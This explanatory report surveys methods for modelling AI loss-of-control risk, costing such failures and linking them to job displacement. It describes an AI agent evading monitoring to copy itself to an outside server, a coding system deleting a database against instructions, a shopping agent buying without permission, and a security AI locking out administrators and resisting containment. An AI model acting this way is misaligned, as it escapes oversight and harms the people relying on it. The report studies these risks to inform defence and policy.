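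The study then found a correlation of −0.76 between the ratings for risk and international governance. This doesn't show that good governance reduces risk, because the study told respondents to rate each condition independently, so nobody rated the effect of one on another. An optimist might rate strong governance as likely and dangerous failures as unlikely without thinking that either caused the other.

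Kilian and colleagues built scenarios by pairing conditions and averaging their ratings. Artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities across many fields, had a likelihood of 0.51, and a competitive race to build it had 0.55, so the pair averaged 0.53. This average cannot be the probability that both happen, because that probability can be no higher than the lower of the two, 0.51. If the two were independent, it would be about 0.28.

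An algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups by how similar their scores were, and each group became a scenario. The least harmful, Balancing Act, has slow progress and countries that turn inward. The most harmful, Emergence, has an arms race and a sudden jump in capability. Because the algorithm grouped conditions by how likely and harmful respondents thought they were, a scenario's parts need not cause or support one another. The survey is most useful as a record of what its respondents feared in 2022. It cannot show how job displacement affects control or governance, because none of its 14 dimensions covers jobs.

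### Event trees and shared causes of failure

An event tree starts with one event and branches at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. Engineers multiply the probabilities along a path through the tree to find how likely that sequence of events is. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of both methods to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

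Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent tries to copy itself to an outside server. Its developer's monitoring has a 10% chance of missing the attempt, and the company that owns the server has a 20% chance of failing to delete the copy. If these failures are independent, the copy survives 2% of the time. But if both companies use the same flawed AI tool to look for intruders, the server's owner is more likely to fail when the developer has already failed. If the owner's chance of failure rises to 60% in that case, the copy survives 6% of the time, three times as often as when the failures are independent.

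Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current AI risk models assume their uncertain numbers are independent, and that the assumption is rarely justified. One reason modellers make it is the work needed to account for dependence. A model with five uncertain numbers has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45.

An event tree has no loops, so it can show that weak monitoring led to a failure but not how later events change the monitoring. A tree might give monitoring a 10% chance of missing a problem. If the developer then dismisses its monitoring staff after several quiet years, that chance rises and someone has to redraw the tree.

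Bayesian networks are diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others. They can represent shared causes, and analysts can update them as new evidence arrives. In their standard form, they cannot contain feedback loops. Analysts can get around this by giving each year its own copy of the network, so that failures in 2027 affect rules in 2028, which affect failures in 2029. This requires estimating many more probabilities. Even without these copies, an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

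Some of the estimates would have little evidence to support them. Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened. Tests of an AI system show whether it can do something dangerous, but not how often it would do so in a company with particular staff, safeguards and attackers.

### Loop diagrams and simulations

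A causal-loop diagram shows factors as words and effects as arrows. An arrow gets a plus sign if the two factors move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and any other loop is reinforcing. If more control failures lead to stronger governance (plus), and stronger governance leads to fewer failures (minus), the loop has one minus sign and is balancing. If displacement weakens governance (minus), and stronger governance limits displacement (minus), the loop has two minus signs and is reinforcing.

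The signs in a causal loop diagram show the direction of feedback but not its strength or speed. Futurium's *Seven Feedback Loops*, an unsigned post on a European Commission platform, describes one loop in which firms automate to compete, workers lose income and spend less, and falling sales lead firms to cut costs by automating further. In another, unemployment causes unrest, which weakens trust in institutions and delays policies that might help. Both loops are conceivable, but the post gives no measured strength for any arrow. It still assigns a 60% likelihood to disruption that society can manage and 10% to a cascade across the whole system, though neither figure can be calculated from the diagram.

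How much a reinforcing loop matters depends on its strength, which the arrows in a diagram don't show. If every 100 lost jobs lead to another 20, the losses soon level off, but if they lead to another 110, the losses grow until something else stops them.

A simulation assigns numbers to the factors and recalculates them each period. In a system-dynamics model, analysts track stocks, such as the number of trained inspectors, and the flows that raise or lower them, such as hiring and retirement. In an agent-based model, they give simulated firms, workers or governments rules of behaviour and let them interact. An economist might have each firm automate a job when the savings exceed the expected cost of failures, then observe the combined effect of thousands of firms following this rule.

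Simulations are especially useful for studying delays. Suppose that control failures start at 10 a year and double annually, and that parliament begins drafting a law in the second year. The law stops nearly all further failures once it takes effect. If that takes one year, 30 failures occur first; if it takes four, 310 do. A causal-loop diagram would show the same balancing loop in both cases, but not the difference in the number of failures.

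These numbers are invented too, and real ones are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues note that when estimates rest on little data, small changes in assumptions can change the result a lot. A detailed simulation can therefore look more certain than a simple diagram even when its evidence is weaker. Jackson and colleagues also doubt that the small field of AI risk modelling has the resources to keep its models current as AI and people's defences change.

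### Pathways and cascades

A pathway diagram traces a risk from a hazard, such as a dangerous capability, through an event to the harm it causes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws such pathways for six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control. These diagrams help readers see where someone could intervene. For example, if an AI system needs money to rent computers before it can spread, banks could help to stop it.

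Chin also distinguishes second-order effects from non-linear risks. A second-order effect is the effect of another effect, such as political instability after mass unemployment. A non-linear risk involves feedback or unexpected interactions, so a small disturbance may have very large results. Political instability after unemployment would form a feedback loop only if it led to further job losses, perhaps because investors left the country. Chin does not estimate the probability of each step, so the pathways show how harm might happen but not which pathway deserves most attention.

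*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause civilisation to collapse. In a decisive catastrophe, one extremely capable AI system causes sudden ruin, while in an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot survive another shock.

In Kasirzadeh's account, such a collapse would start with a perturbation, an initial disturbance such as a flaw in an AI system that many banks use. The disturbance spreads through connections between systems, perhaps when the banks all sell the same assets. A cascade follows if one failure causes larger or more numerous ones, as when falling prices force more sales. Beyond a critical threshold, the whole system changes abruptly and may not return to its earlier state.

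A thought experiment set in 2040 combines these steps. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political resistance to taxation has prevented a universal basic income from making up for the losses. Misinformation and surveillance have destroyed much of the public's trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust hinders the repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

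In this story, displacement makes society less able to withstand the cyberattack but does not cause it, so displacement could make a control failure more harmful without making it more frequent. Readers cannot tell from the story how much displacement matters, because so much else has gone wrong by 2040. Perhaps a continent-wide blackout would be just as disastrous at full employment. To find out, a modeller would have to simulate the same attack on two societies that differ only in their job losses.

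Critics could object that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that spread worldwide. The example supports the claim that disruption can travel quickly, but it is weaker evidence for irreversible collapse, since connections also let countries send one another vaccines, money and engineers.

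Another objection is that the accumulation of many small harms is too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that a complex account is more realistic and can guide monitoring for early warning signs. But officials would need to know what level of unemployment or distrust is dangerous, and Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds to later research. The paper also proposes system-dynamics simulations as a next step, and without them the cascade remains a clear but untested hypothesis.

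### Events that nobody has imagined

Each of these methods starts from a list of things that could happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses the events missing from that list. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past events will miss the last two groups.

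The proposed solution is to have scenario writers and insurance underwriters take turns. The writers describe a catastrophe in detail, and the underwriters estimate its probability and cost. The writers then use these estimates to revise the story or invent another. Carpenter and colleagues recommend that the two groups work independently, which might also stop underwriters from overestimating a disaster because they helped make it vivid.

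US insurers already use detailed scenarios to assess terrorism risk. For a government data request in 2024, they estimated their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so an insurer could count the buildings and workers it covered nearby. An equally detailed AI scenario might specify which hospital systems an escaped AI agent disrupts and how many trained staff remain to run them by hand. Insurers could then estimate how much earlier layoffs would add to their losses.

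Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model in which catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate and each causes a loss of random size. In this model, a catastrophe this year does not affect the chance of another next year. A real catastrophe might lower that chance by leading to better rules, or raise it by bankrupting the agency that enforces them. To account for this feedback, an insurer would need a model in which the rate can change.

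### Comparing several models

The experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* broadly expected the field to need several models, because different decisions require different ones. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on the best response can matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. For example, the estimated yearly damage from control failures might be £1 billion in one model and £20 billion in another. If backup staff in hospitals would prevent more harm than a new reporting rule in both models, a government has some reason to pay for the staff first.

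Agreement between models is less convincing if they all omit the same factor. Jackson and colleagues place labour displacement outside their scope, and the 2022 survey had no dimension for it. Models built within those limits could all identify the same ways to reduce control failures and still miss any failures that job losses help to cause.

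## How a control failure causes economic loss

A control failure can cost money in three ways. Suppose a supermarket chain's AI ordering agent starts buying ten times too much fresh food. The food that rots is direct damage. To stop the agent, the chain disconnects its warehouses from the network. This also halts deliveries that were ordered correctly, and the lost sales are a cost of containment. Staff then place orders by hand until engineers find the fault. If they are slower and less accurate than the agent was before it failed, the resulting loss is the cost of withdrawing AI from work that depends on it.

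Some control failures cause no economic loss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering that separates a hazard, a state that can lead to harm, from the harm itself. For example, an AI system that runs a dam and ignores its operators is a hazard even in dry weather, but it causes a loss only if the river rises before the operators regain control.

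### Three degrees of control failure

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) estimated what loss of control might cost by collecting scenarios in which it happens. The team at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome precisely enough for the team to estimate its cost.

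Stix and colleagues then divided control failures into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

In two real cases, AI systems deviated from their users' instructions. A coding system wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing, and a shopping agent made a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

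Stix and colleagues separate deviation from bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic losses. They based this figure on a 2011 assessment, led by the US Department of Homeland Security, of which incidents could threaten the whole nation. The assessment set a minimum of $1 billion in losses for a cyberattack on data, which they adjusted for inflation. This was its highest economic threshold; it required losses of only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to power stations, Stix and colleagues would therefore call it a deviation, although the assessment would count a cyberattack that did the same damage as a national-level event.

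All 12 scenarios involved losses above $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not have smaller events in mind when they write about loss of control. Another possible reason is that few people bother to write detailed scenarios about small losses.

### What the scenarios would cost

Eight of the 12 scenarios describe bounded loss of control. The table shows six of these, leaving out two pandemics.

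| What happens | Estimated cost | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals from financial institutions | $3 billion | The stolen money |
| An AI email assistant gradually makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Medical care for extra cases of anxiety in the US |
| AI systems that run the power grid cause blackouts | $2.26 trillion | The value of the missing electricity |
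| Military AI systems draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | Lost trade, without the direct costs of fighting |
| A security AI locks staff out of hospitals, ports and government systems | $13.3 trillion | Hurricane damage, scaled up to the whole US |
| People shut down a network of automated companies | $16.7 trillion | A fall in world output like that of 1929–1932 |

The two pandemic scenarios have estimated costs of $14.4 trillion and $120 trillion. The other four scenarios all end in extinction, and each has an estimated cost of $543.5 trillion.

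### Three months of blackouts

In a story by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, US utilities hand control of the power grid to AI systems that turn out to pursue the wrong target. The systems impose blackouts to balance supply and demand. Frightened customers buy batteries, which adds to demand and leads to tighter restrictions. Governments eventually remove AI from critical infrastructure, and public services get worse.

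Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the US would go unmet for three months. They multiplied this unmet demand by the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers lose for each unit of electricity they want but can't get. That value is much higher than the price of electricity because a bakery without power, for example, loses bread and customers.

The values came from Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), a survey for the operator of the main Texas grid. Brattle asked households what they would pay to avoid various outages and businesses what the outages would cost them. The average, weighted by electricity use, was $35,685 per megawatt-hour for a one-hour outage, $10,435 for eight hours and $13,581 for 16 hours. Stix and colleagues used a range of $10,000 to $15,000, based on outages of eight to 16 hours.

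Customers in the EU and the US bought about 6,571 million megawatt-hours in 2023, or roughly 1,640 million every three months. The two ends of the estimate are

$$82 \text{ million MWh} \times \$10{,}000 = \$0.82 \text{ trillion}$$

$$246 \text{ million MWh} \times \$15{,}000 = \$3.69 \text{ trillion}$$

and their average is $2.26 trillion. (Stix and colleagues print the lower figure as $0.82 billion, which is a slip.) Dividing $2.26 trillion by the average shortfall of 164 million megawatt-hours gives an implied value of about $13,800 per megawatt-hour. This is above the middle of their price range, $12,500, because they paired the higher price with the larger shortfall. Using the middle value for both would give $2.05 trillion.

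The American share of the estimate is about $1.3 trillion, or 18% of what the US economy produces in three months. That is a large loss for a shortage of about 10% of the country's electricity, partly because the survey values assume outages without warning on a weekday afternoon. With warning, a factory could move its shifts. The same shortage would also cost roughly a tenth as much if it fell entirely on households, for which Brattle found a value of only $1,091 to $1,407 per megawatt-hour in outages of eight to 16 hours. A government that could still ration electricity might therefore avoid much of the loss.

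Nobody in the survey considered a three-month outage. Over that time, some customers would buy generators, which would lower the cost, but some firms would go bankrupt, which would raise it. Texans' answers about an outage on a single day don't show which effect would be larger, especially in Europe.

### Problems with the estimates

The inputs are partly fictional. Kalra and Boudreaux wrote that blackouts became longer and more frequent, and Stix and colleagues assumed the 5 to 15% and the three months. If Stix and colleagues had assumed six months, the cost would have doubled. They do not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

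*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step from a first failure to a catastrophe needs its own evidence. The deleted database shows that an AI system can disobey an instruction, but not that utilities would give such a system control of the grid or that engineers would be unable to regain control.

Cost is also a poor measure of severity. The theft estimate includes $3 billion in stolen money, but theft transfers money, so the economy as a whole may lose less than the victims do. The estimates for the larger pandemic and the blackout differ partly because only the pandemic estimate includes deaths. Stix and colleagues valued 2 to 2.8 billion pandemic deaths at $50,000 each, while the blackout estimate includes none, even though some patients depend on electrical equipment at home.

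Stix and colleagues also use the cost figure to measure persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. This works badly for the email assistant scenario, where people take years to notice the problem but the estimate covers only one year of medical costs. As a result, a very persistent harm looks easy to stop. They acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect measure and suggest effects on health or wellbeing as alternatives.

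### Taking AI out of work that depends on it

The two most expensive scenarios in the table involve taking AI out of service. In one, a security AI spreads through government, banking, healthcare and transport because it prevents so many cyberattacks. It then treats human delays as a danger and locks administrators out. People take the affected systems offline, but recovery is slow because the few staff can't access the records.

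Stix and colleagues compared this with two hurricanes. Hurricane Maria did damage equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's yearly output in 2017, and applying that percentage to the US gave an upper estimate of $25.4 trillion. Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, gave a lower estimate of $1.28 trillion. The upper figure may be much too high, because a hurricane destroys buildings that a software failure would leave standing. But the comparison with Sandy may also understate the loss, because nurses and port workers in 2012 knew how to do their jobs without AI.

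None of the 12 estimates adjusts for how many people could do the work if the AI failed. Suppose two hospitals each use AI to schedule 100 operations a day, a job that ten people used to do by hand. The first hospital has kept eight of them and the second has kept two. If the AI is out of service for 20 days and each person can schedule ten operations a day, the first hospital loses 400 operations and the second loses 1,600. The second hospital's loss is four times as large because it had displaced more of its schedulers before the failure.

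Keeping the six extra schedulers also costs the hospital money every year. If outages are rare, managers may reasonably decide to do without this backup. But they may also underestimate its value, because patients bear much of the harm when an operation is cancelled.

The automated companies scenario in a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell is almost entirely about withdrawal. In the better of its endings, people shut the companies down and then face decades of economic dislocation, and possibly famine. Stix and colleagues assumed a 15% fall in world output, as in the first three years of the Great Depression, and called this extremely conservative because it leaves out the later decades. The comparison also leaves out lost skills. Most unemployed workers in 1932 could have returned to their old jobs if employers had wanted them, but an economy that automated its jobs long ago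 might have few people left who could do them.

### What containment costs

The cost of containment depends partly on whether the AI system resists it. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, such as a runaway interaction between many AI systems, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system deliberately undermines human control. An accidental incident tends to stop once engineers break the connections between the systems. Automatic circuit-breakers suit this kind of incident because operators can reset them quickly. An adversarial system may adapt to each measure, so authorities have to escalate step by step and keep every restriction in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. Even if both incidents did the same damage at first, the adversarial one would probably cost more to contain.

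Gruetzemacher also sorts responses into three classes:

| Class | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident | Who or what the response disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic off-switches and mandatory human checks | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system | At most a single data centre |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, and splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power | Cloud services, networks and robots |
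| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries at once | Shutdown of power and production | Medical, food and water supplies, possibly for billions of people |

He proposes that authorities use a class of response only when the incident does roughly as much damage as the response would. He would reserve the most severe class, a shutdown, for cases where humanity is about to lose power over its future. He would generally not let an automatic circuit-breaker trigger the shutdown, since a false alarm would itself be a disaster.

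Gruetzemacher doesn't estimate the cost of these classes, but the Texas survey can be used for a rough calculation. The EU and the US use about 18 million megawatt-hours a day. At the survey's value for a 16-hour outage, losing all of it for one day would cost about $245 billion, and losing it for nine days would cost roughly as much as the three months of partial blackouts. The true figure would probably be higher, because the survey's respondents could count on shops and hospitals elsewhere still having power.

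### Preparing to order a shutdown

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be readier to order containment if they have prepared for its side effects, for example with food supplies and backup power. A simple model shows the reasoning. Suppose that a shutdown costs $C$ whether or not the threat is real, that it prevents a loss of $L$ if the threat is real, and that the probability of a real threat is $p$. On average, ordering the shutdown is worthwhile when

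$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

To use invented figures, if the shutdown would cost £50 billion and the loss would be £500 billion, leaders should act when they think there is more than a 10% chance that the threat is real. If preparation cuts the cost of the shutdown to £20 billion, that threshold falls to 4%. Job displacement would raise the threshold, because a shutdown costs more when few people can do the work by hand.

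The claim is plausible, but Gruetzemacher does not test it. He limits it to adversarial incidents, because circuit-breakers trip automatically. Real leaders may also weigh the harms differently, since voters would see the damage from a shutdown but not the disaster it prevented. If leaders are ready to act on every threat that they think has a 5% chance of being real, 19 out of 20 of the shutdowns they order will be unnecessary, even if their estimates are right. Good preparation could also encourage utilities to give AI more control, because they would expect to survive a failure.

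### When many firms use the same AI

A failure becomes more expensive when it hits many firms at once. Suppose that each of three banks cannot process payments on one day in 100. If their failures are independent, all three will fail together on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If all three depend on the same AI model and fail only when it fails, this will happen three or four times a year. Each bank has as many outages as before, but each outage does more harm because customers have no working bank to turn to.

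*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) cites the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a possible risk to the whole financial system. A single firm can't see how many others depend on its supplier, and can do little about their shared dependence. The UK's Critical Third Parties regime is meant to address this problem by letting financial regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms. In July 2026, the major AI and cloud companies were still waiting to learn whether the regime would cover them.

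*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, repeats an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have 80% of the market for the models that other companies build on. It also gives two reasons why a fault in one model might not reach all their customers. Each company offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and developers repair and replace software quickly.

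Several AI agents are a weaker safeguard if they all run on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that such agents can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable. For example, if an accountant asks three copies of one model to check an invoice, all three may make the same mistake.

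Whether more suppliers would help depends on the type of failure. If one supplier's servers go down, a firm with a contract elsewhere can switch. But separately developed models may make similar mistakes because, as Bengio and colleagues note, they seem to process information in similar ways. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that when AI agents in financial markets received misleading information, mispricing was five to seven times as high as in a comparison without them, because the agents made similar mistakes. Using models from more companies did not address the main cause. The study left out features of real markets that could make the effect larger or smaller.

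Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether reliance on one system is bad in general. They warn against relying on a quick comparison with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk that the whole harvest fails. For instance, they doubt that using one algorithm for all hiring or lending decisions makes it more likely that the same people get rejected everywhere. But their argument is about the fairness and quality of decisions, so it gives little reason to worry less about outages.

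### Temporary job loss and lasting displacement

An AI outage can put people out of work without displacing them. If an insurer's AI fails and the insurer sends 60 claims handlers home unpaid for ten working days, they lose 600 days of work in total. They lose this work because their jobs depend on the AI, not because it has taken them over. If the insurer instead replaces them permanently with AI, they lose about 13,200 days of work in the first year, and the jobs don't come back when the system is running well.

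The two could look alike in unemployment figures for a single month. To tell them apart, researchers could compare employment before the outage with employment several months after the system recovers, and compare the insurer with similar firms that used a different supplier. They would also have to look for job gains, since some firms may hire people to do the work by hand during an outage.

A temporary loss can become permanent if small firms run out of money during a long outage and their staff have no jobs to return to. A few firms might afterwards keep more people as a backup, which would reverse some earlier displacement. Adding all the idle claims handlers' lost wages to the value of the output they would have produced would overstate the total loss, because those wages are already part of that value.

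## How the reliability of AI systems affects job displacement

Reliability, meaning how consistently an AI system does what its operators intend, can increase or limit job displacement. An unreliable system may make ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an invoice, or act outside its limits, such as paying the invoice without permission. An employer who sees these failures has a reason to keep people to do or check the work. That reason disappears if the system improves or if its failures stay hidden.

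### Why visible failures protect jobs

Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer pays its staff £12 for each claim they handle. An AI system can handle a claim for £2, and a person can check the result for another £5. Checkers catch every error, and each uncaught error costs the insurer £500. If the system gets a share $p$ of claims wrong, a claim costs £7 with checking and, on average, £2 + £500$p$ without it. Checking therefore saves money when the error rate is above 1%.

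An insurer with 60 claims handlers would keep 25 of them as checkers if its AI system had an error rate of 2%, but none if the rate were 0.5%. Another 25 people would therefore lose their jobs with the more reliable system.

The insurer might also dismiss the checkers even if the AI system has not improved. If customers bear half the cost of each error, the insurer stops checking once the error rate falls below 2%. If the insurer notices only one error in ten, a system that gets 5% of claims wrong appears to get 0.5% wrong. The insurer then stops checking, although each claim costs it £27, more than twice what it used to pay its staff per claim.

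The UK scenarios rest on similar reasoning. The Government Office for Science suggests that in Slow Burn, where employers give AI little freedom, displacement could grow after 2030 if reliability and public trust keep improving. In Open Frontier, AI systems are less secure, and concerns about this deter many organisations, but others still give the systems considerable access.

Reliability makes it possible to replace workers, but other factors affect whether employers do so. People trust AI in both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but mass displacement occurs only in Transformation Economy.

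### The Anthropic Institute's model

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate how AI could change US output, pay and unemployment by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper. Anthropic develops the Claude AI models and has a commercial interest in what people expect AI to do for the economy, although the paper presents its views as the authors' own.

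Some of the model's starting values also come from Anthropic's data. Korinek and colleagues use data on the tasks people do with Claude to estimate how much work AI affects, and they base the lowest automation rate partly on Claude conversations. But the productivity gains they start with are about a quarter as large as the gain Anthropic's researchers estimated from such conversations. Readers can replace the scenario values with their own in an online tool.

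The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62.4% of workers. The rest work in all other occupations, such as construction and cleaning. AI directly affects only the tasks in cognitive occupations, because the model leaves out advances in robots.

The calculation starts with three numbers:

- $m$ is the share of the economy's work that AI could affect, measured by the wages that employers pay for it.
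- $d$ is the share of that work for which people actually use AI.
- $a$ is the productivity gain when they do, as a natural logarithm. A value of 0.45 means about 57% more output for the same cost.

Multiplying $m$ by $d$ gives the share of all work done with AI. In mid-2026 this is 14% × 10%, or 1.4%. The resulting gain in productivity across the economy is approximately

$$0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

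The 0.6 is the labour share before AI. In the middle scenario for 2030, $m$ is 0.30, $d$ is 0.40 and $a$ is 0.45, so productivity rises by about 3.2%. Output rises by more because businesses also invest in more capital, such as computers.

### From automated tasks to unemployment

Two more numbers describe the effect on workers. The automation share, $\psi$, is the share of AI's work that it does alone, while people do the rest with its help. The reinstatement ratio, $\rho$, is the number of new human tasks that appear for every task automated. If AI automates 100 tasks and 25 new human tasks appear, such as reviewing AI-written care plans, $\rho$ is 0.25.

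Employment in the other occupations has to grow by roughly

$$(1-\rho)\,\psi m d + (1-\sigma)(1-\psi)\,m d a$$

The first term covers tasks that AI takes over, minus new tasks. The second covers workers whom AI makes faster, so employers need fewer of them for the same output. Lower costs also increase demand for their work, and $\sigma$ measures the strength of this effect. Korinek and colleagues set $\sigma$ at 0.5, so the extra demand uses up half of the labour saved.

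In the middle scenario, the two terms are 0.068 and 0.007, so employment outside the cognitive occupations must grow by about 7.4%. The same number of people is 4.5% of the cognitive group, which is larger. In the full simulation, cognitive employment falls by only 3.9%, partly because the simulation counts only from mid-2026.

If $\sigma$ were above 1, the second term would be negative, and a reliable AI assistant would increase the number of cognitive jobs. Published estimates of $\sigma$ fall on both sides of 1. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, reports that some economists who reviewed the work doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

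In the model, the number of unemployed people rises each month with quits and layoffs and falls with hires, which depend on how many jobs employers advertise and how effectively people search. Office workers search less effectively outside cognitive occupations, because a software engineer, for example, can't quickly become an electrician. In normal times, the model treats their search as 17% as effective as that of someone from a non-cognitive occupation. The middle scenario lowers this to 8% and the extreme scenario to 4%, because many people would be trying to switch at once.

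Automation reduces the labour share of income because money that would have paid wages for a task goes to the owners of capital instead. New human tasks return some of this money to workers. So does the remaining human work, which becomes more expensive relative to automated work and takes up a larger part of spending. A higher return on capital, however, lowers the labour share. In the middle scenario, these effects together reduce the labour share from 60% to 56%.

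### Three scenarios for 2030

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
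| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive workers' pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first four rows are assumptions and the rest are results. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that reviewers disagreed about the range. Some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated changes already visible in the data.

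In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of the work that cognitive workers did in 2025. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the others earn less than they would have without AI. Builders and cleaners earn a third more because labour in their occupations is scarce. Total labour income hardly changes, because labour's share of output falls from about 60% to 45% while output grows by 32%. Almost all the extra output therefore goes to owners of capital. A transfer of about 9% of national output would restore the cognitive workers' lost income, but the model does not include a government that could make the transfer.

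### What US adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also wanted to know which scenario the public expects. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. It asked what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new job.

The median respondent expected AI to match professionals by 2030 at six of eight tasks, which ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also expected people to use AI for 40% of what it can do, with about half of that use automated. They expected displaced workers to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

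Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 respondents who answered every question about 2030. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with output 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6%. Anthropic's public guide gives an output gain of 10%. The survey did not ask about output or unemployment, so these figures are not the public's own forecasts.

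Answers about AI's abilities also depended heavily on the question. The median cognitive worker expected AI to be capable of 71% of knowledge work by 2030 based on the eight tasks, but only 27% when asked about their own working hours. Using the 27% figure would make $m$ about 0.17, below even the modest scenario's 0.20.

The survey captures some doubts about reliability, because respondents had to account for the time people spend checking and fixing AI's work. About 30% said that AI saved no time. Korinek and colleagues counted the answer "it takes longer" as a gain of zero, reasoning that people could stop using AI if it slowed them down. This assumes that people notice the slowdown. An accountant who saves an hour with AI but spends two hours the following spring correcting its mistake might still report a gain.

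### How much the results depend on pay and capital

The unemployment figure for the extreme scenario depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. When demand for cognitive workers falls, employers can cut pay and keep more staff, or hold pay steady and dismiss more people. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between current pay and the level that would keep everyone employed closes each year. They then tested other speeds:

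| Part of the pay gap left after a year | Cognitive workers' pay compared with no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| 50% | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| 75% | −2.9% | 21.7% |
| 90% | +2.8% | 24.0% |

The same amount of automation can therefore leave unemployment among cognitive workers slightly below its normal level or raise it to almost one in four. The unemployment rate alone would be a poor measure of displacement here, because in the first row almost everybody has a job but cognitive workers have lost more than two-fifths of their pay.

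In the extreme scenario, average pay is up to 30.1% higher than without AI if businesses can easily obtain more capital, such as computers and data centres. If the supply of capital responds weakly to demand, average pay is 9.2% lower, because owners of scarce capital can charge more for it. Labour's share of income falls in both cases, to between 41.2% and 49.1%.

Korinek and colleagues describe a combination of assumptions that is particularly bad for workers. AI spreads and raises productivity as in the substantial scenario, but it automates as much work as in the extreme one, creates no new tasks, and capital is scarce. Output rises by 7.2%, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of that gain. None of these tests varies how often AI fails.

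### Where control failures would enter the model

Korinek and colleagues' model does not include control failures. They list catastrophic risks and political economy among the forces they omit, and Anthropic also lists policy responses as an omission. The model's government only collects a tax and spends it on research. There are no regulators or unemployment benefits. The model also leaves out the fall in consumer demand that cancels most of the growth in the UK scenario, Transformation Economy, so the model's high growth figures do not show that the scenario is wrong.

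An analyst could still represent control failures by changing the model's existing parameters. Employers who saw AI act outside its limits might use it less, which would lower $d$. They might keep using it but put a person in charge of each task, which would lower $\psi$. Or they might change nothing and accept the losses, which would lower $a$.

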